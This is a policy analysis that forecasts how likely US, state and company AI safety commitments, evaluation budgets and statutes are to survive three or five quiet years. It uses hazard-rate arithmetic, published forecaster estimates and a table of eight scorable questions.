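The strongest combination would probably be a legal duty to admit evaluators, fees to pay them, and a regulator that could act on their findings. An unfriendly administration could still appoint a regulator who ignored the findings, but that would be harder to hide if the evaluators could publish them.

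### The cost of durability

Arrangements that make rules hard to repeal protect bad rules as well as good ones. In 1957 Congress required a public hearing before the government could permit a new nuclear reactor, and for more than sixty years the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the NRC, had to hold one on each construction permit even if nobody objected. The hearing could add months to a project. The requirement survived because repealing it took an act of Congress and few voters had heard of it, which would also have protected a useful safeguard.

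AI rules will probably go out of date faster than nuclear ones. If a 2023 law had made Anthropic's quick biology tests the permanent standard, every developer would now have to run tests that Anthropic found no longer show whether a model is dangerous. A standards body run by today's largest developers could also choose tests that only they can afford. David Sacks has this danger in mind when he accuses them of wanting a cartel.

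It makes more sense to entrench the ability to evaluate AI systems than any particular test. A statute could settle who pays the evaluators, what they may see and what they may publish, and leave the tests and thresholds to a body that must revise them every year or two. If the danger turned out to be small, the evaluators' own reports would be the best argument for lighter rules. But an evaluator with guaranteed funding could also be bad at the job, and a longer mandate would keep it in place for longer. This is another reason to require evaluators to publish their evidence, so that other researchers can catch their errors.

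## A forecast for three and five quiet years

Suppose major incidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of getting through *T* years without one is

exp(−*rT*)

At 0.1 incidents a year, five quiet years have a probability of exp(−0.5), or about 61%. Other rates give very different answers:

| Major incidents a year | Three quiet years | Five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
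| 0.03 | 91% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 61% |
| 0.23 | 50% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 8% |

The formula assumes that incidents are independent. *Aggregation Among Binary, Count, and Duration Models* derives the standard models of event counts and waiting times from the same assumption. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because criminals can copy a successful attack and developers can fix the flaw that made it possible.

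### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts imply rates from about 0.03 to 0.24 major incidents a year. The lowest comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, or roughly 0.03 a year. The same rough calculation gives 31% by 2035, so the experts seem to expect the rate to rise.

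That rate is too low for a threshold of $1 billion. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and either could easily cost $5 billion without killing anyone.

Amateur forecasters have expected major incidents to be much more common. In early 2025, 136 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on a forecasting website. Together they gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which works out at about 0.23 a year. On Manifold, a market that uses play money, traders on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends quietly, those prices leave a 39% chance of four more quiet years:

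(1 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.39

That is a rate of about 0.24 a year.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares questions like these and gives reasons for caution. The Metaculus question requires a malfunction, so a terrorist attack using a model that worked as intended would not count. Manifold traders once gave a disaster with 10,000 deaths a 56% chance and one with at least 1,000 deaths a 55% chance. Those odds are inconsistent, because the second question includes every disaster covered by the first. Few people had bet on either question.

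MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be below 0.9^18, or about 15%. That would be a far worse outlook, but the categories overlap, and a catastrophe could also be intangible, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cautions that its numbers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

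A rate of 0.1 to 0.15 major incidents a year seems reasonable. The 2026 panel used too high a threshold for damage, and the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts date from before much of the recent quiet. At that rate, the chance of three quiet years is about 70%, and the chance of five is about 50%. If the rate started at 0.1 and grew 30% a year, the chance of five quiet years would be closer to 40%.

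### The survival formula

The same mathematics can describe a safety commitment. Let *h* be its hazard rate, here the yearly chance of losing most of its force. Its chance of surviving *T* years is

*S(T)* = exp(−*hT*)

For example, a law with a 5% annual hazard has a chance of about 0.05/365 of failing on any given day. To last five years it has to get through 1,825 days in a row, and its chance of doing so is

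(1 − 0.05/365)^1825 ≈ exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78

Now give the law an expiry date at the end of year three and a 70% chance of renewal. Its chance of lasting five years falls to

0.78 × 0.70 ≈ 0.55

Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the hazard rate of a frontier AI law. But the example shows how much one uncertain renewal can lower a law's chance of survival. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, a permanent law would take about 12 years to fall to the same 55% chance.

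The hazard rate is unlikely to be constant, because young agencies and laws seem to become more vulnerable over their first several years. Suppose a law's hazard rate is 2% in its first year and rises by two percentage points each year, to 10% in the fifth. Its chance of lasting five years is 74%, the same as with a constant 6%, but its chance of lasting three years is 89% instead of 84%. Safety commitments could therefore seem secure at the end of 2029 even though their risk of failing is rising.

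### Estimates for five kinds of commitment

A commitment survives in substance if it still makes somebody do most of what it required in December 2026. Company safety teams have to keep most of their current share of staff and computing power. A public evaluation budget has to keep at least 80% of its purchasing power and still pay for tests of new models. A statute survives if its main duties still bind developers and a regulator can enforce them. A federal replacement with similar duties also counts as survival.

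| Commitment | Historical comparison | Chance after three quiet years | Chance after five quiet years | Main reason it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledges | Developers' retreat from their first pledges | 20–45% | 10–30% | A law or joint agreement could bind every rival |
| Company safety teams | Shuttle workforce after Challenger; OpenAI's closed teams | 50–70% | 35–55% | AI agents could do the work of missing staff |
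| Public evaluation budgets | Preparedness grants after 2001 | 60–80% | 50–70% | Budgets are so small that one good year could multiply them |
| Statutes with no expiry date | Young federal programs; Dodd-Frank | 75–90% | 60–80% | Congress could preempt state laws without replacing them |
| Statutes that expire after three years | Assault weapons ban, CFATS, drug-review fees | 45–70% | 40–60% | A spending bill could carry the renewal |

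These figures are judgments informed by the history, and no formula produced them. The three-year figure for expiring statutes includes the renewal vote.

Four leading developers weakened or dropped their unilateral pause pledges within about three years of the first pledge. A hazard rate of 35% a year would fit that record, and it would give a pledge a 35% chance of lasting three years and a 17% chance of lasting five. The remaining pledges are easier to keep because most depend on what rivals do, so they may last longer than the originals but restrain companies less.

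**Company safety teams.** The estimate is for safety's share of the company, which can fall even while the team grows.

**Public evaluation budgets** would just pass the test after five years if they fell at the preparedness grants' average rate, but they would fail if they fell at the grants' faster early rate.

CAISI could get much more than that. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for it through fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said that was not enough and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until lawmakers could work out the right amount.

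CAISI may have more urgent problems than money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It would be much less likely to pass a test based on published results than one based on its budget.

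**Statutes with no expiry date.** The most encouraging evidence comes from *How long do policy changes matter*, in which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or failed in American referendums since 1900. Freitas-Groff reports that just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

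This data is best explained by people no longer thinking about a policy once the vote is over. Fading attention would then protect a safety law, because its opponents would lose interest as well as its supporters. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support over time, which counts against the theory that policies last because they build a coalition of defenders.

The range of 60% to 80% after five years is far lower than the study's average loss of 20% in a century, or about 0.2% a year, would suggest. One reason for the gap is that the study counted whether a policy or some version of it was in place, which could include an unenforced law. Policies that had more news coverage before the vote also lasted less well, and there were signs that policies open to negotiation did too. Frontier AI laws get a lot of coverage, and their thresholds are easy to negotiate. In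 Europe, changes soon after enactment are common enough that Brenner and Fazekas, in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift*, studied whether better analysis beforehand can prevent them.

For statutes that expire, the length of the term matters as much as the chance of renewal. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended developers' duties after three years, but GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the draft would also have extended the 2015 cyber-sharing law through fiscal 2035. If Congress gave AI duties a term that long, they would face no renewal vote in five quiet years, and the estimate for permanent statutes would fit them better.

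### What would move the estimates

The estimates assume that AI progress stays fast, that control of the federal government remains divided for at least two years, and that near misses become somewhat less frequent than in 2026. Changing one assumption at a time might move the five-year estimates by roughly these numbers of percentage points:

| Commitment | AI progress slows | One party controls Washington from 2029 | Near misses continue at the 2026 rate |
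|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledges | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Company safety teams | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Public evaluation budgets | −10 | −10 to +10 | +10 |
| Statutes with no expiry date | −5 | −10 to +5 | +5 |
| Statutes that expire after three years | −10 | −15 to +10 | +15 |

Slower progress would make AI less alarming and probably less profitable, which would hurt safety budgets and teams. It would help pledges to pause a little, because a company loses less by waiting when the next model is only slightly better. It would also make a quiet period more likely and the erosion of commitments less dangerous. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median forecast for 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

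Democrats will take over the majority in Congress in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), and President Trump's term runs until January 2029. Agencies are safer under divided government, so the riskier time for federal bodies probably starts in the third year of a quiet period. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, but think the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

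*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015), a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, found that repeals are most likely when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority. Under its model, a standard increase in party unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208% in 1995, when Republicans had just regained both chambers. Republicans who won back Congress in 2028 would have been out of the majority for only two years, so an increase that large is unlikely. If Democrats won the White House and kept Congress, they might strengthen the federal rules instead, so the table's figures for party control run in both directions.

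Continued near misses would help most with renewals, since supporters of an expiring law could cite recent incidents. They would also give governments reasons to act. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But CAISI's troubles came in a year full of alarming incidents, so near misses don't reliably strengthen the bodies meant to investigate them.

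### Why commitments could fail together

The same event can weaken several commitments at once, so their chances of surviving aren't independent. If they were, five commitments with a 70% chance each would all survive 17% of the time and all fail about 0.2% of the time.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a political climate hostile to AI rules. In that climate each commitment has a 35% chance of surviving, and otherwise each has an 85% chance. The average is still 70%:

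0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.70

But the chance that all five fail rises to about 3.5%, some 14 times what it would be if the commitments were independent. The chance that all five survive also rises, to 31%. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore overestimate the chance of a mixed result.

A single federal law could preempt the California, New York and Illinois acts at once. Because the three acts share so much text, a court ruling that one of them violates free speech would threaten the other two. For forecasting, they should count as little more than one law.

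Company commitments have shared weaknesses too. When one developer drops a promise, its rivals have a new reason to drop theirs. A fall in AI share prices could reduce funding for safety teams at several companies, along with the wealth that pays for outside research. Such a fall is easy to imagine, since Klaassen and colleagues describe a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology stocks in the days after the November midterms.

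Britain's testing institute and the EU's law offer some protection because Congress can't repeal or defund them. But American companies and officials can also press European governments to loosen their rules.

### Quiet years compared with the years after an incident

Existing statutes would be more likely to survive after a major incident. For those with no expiry date, a reasonable estimate of the chance of surviving five years would be 80% to 95%, compared with 60% to 80% in quiet years. Public evaluation budgets might have an 80% to 90% chance of surviving. These post-incident estimates would be lower if the incident were only just above the threshold.

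A crisis can also destroy institutions. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had regulated those lenders, and gave its work to other bodies. Carpenter and Lewis cite it as an agency that ended because of a highly visible failure. If a model that CAISI had tested and cleared caused a disaster, CAISI could easily be abolished too, even if the test had been sensible.

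New rules written in a crisis may not last either. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repeals laws made for a war soon after the war ends. As an illustration, suppose a major incident gives Congress a 50% chance of passing an emergency AI law, and the law then has a hazard rate of 15% a year. The chance that the incident produces a law still in force five years later is

0.50 × exp(−0.75) ≈ 24%

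Some of those surviving laws would also target the wrong danger, because legislators would focus on whatever had just happened. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for instance, they might require strict tests for hacking and ignore biological weapons. In a quiet year they would have more time to examine several kinds of near misses, but less reason to pass any laws.

### Eight questions for scoring the forecast

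The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Eight questions are too few to separate skill from luck, but enough to reveal a forecast that was badly wrong.

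The forecast questions have to be precise. Two days after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction closely resembled the event the panel had been asked to predict, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

The budget question also needs a clear baseline, because published figures for CAISI's current funding conflict. Roll Call and the Associated Press both give $10 million, while another figure in circulation is $15 million. If the lower figure is right, the center's funding has not grown since 2024. Fiscal 2027 can't serve as the baseline yet because the final amounts are unsettled and the government's stopgap funding expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The best sources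 will be the final spending acts and their accompanying statements, such as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

The first question is whether the period will stay quiet. The other forecasts apply only if it does, so a major incident would cancel any of them whose deadline had not yet passed.

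| Question | Deadline | Source | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Since January 1, 2027, has every event traced to AI stayed at or below 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, ignoring share prices? | December 31, 2031 | Official investigations, court findings and insurers' loss estimates | 50% |
| 2. Does Anthropic still promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained? | December 31, 2029 | Its current policy, compared with version 3.0 | 35% |
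| 3. Have at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the share of staff or computing power they devoted to safety in 2029? | June 30, 2030 | Company reports and the Future of Life Institute's survey | 20% |
| 4. Did Congress provide CAISI or its successor with at least $10 million for fiscal 2030, in 2026 dollars? | March 31, 2030 | The final spending act, its explanatory statement and the consumer price index | 75% |
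| 5. Did CAISI or its successor publish test results for at least three frontier models during 2029? | January 31, 2030 | The center's website | 40% |
| 6. Do SB 53's framework and incident-reporting duties, or federal duties at least as strict, still bind three or more developers? | December 31, 2031 | State and federal statutes; developers' published frameworks | 75% |
| 7. Has a regulator or court fined a developer for breaking a safety duty in the California, New York or Illinois act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models? | December 31, 2031 | Announcements by attorneys general, New York's financial regulator and the European Commission | 45% |
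| 8. If Congress passes a frontier AI law that expires before December 2031, does it renew the developers' duties with a gap of no more than 30 days? | 30 days after the expiry date | The official record of federal laws | 65% |
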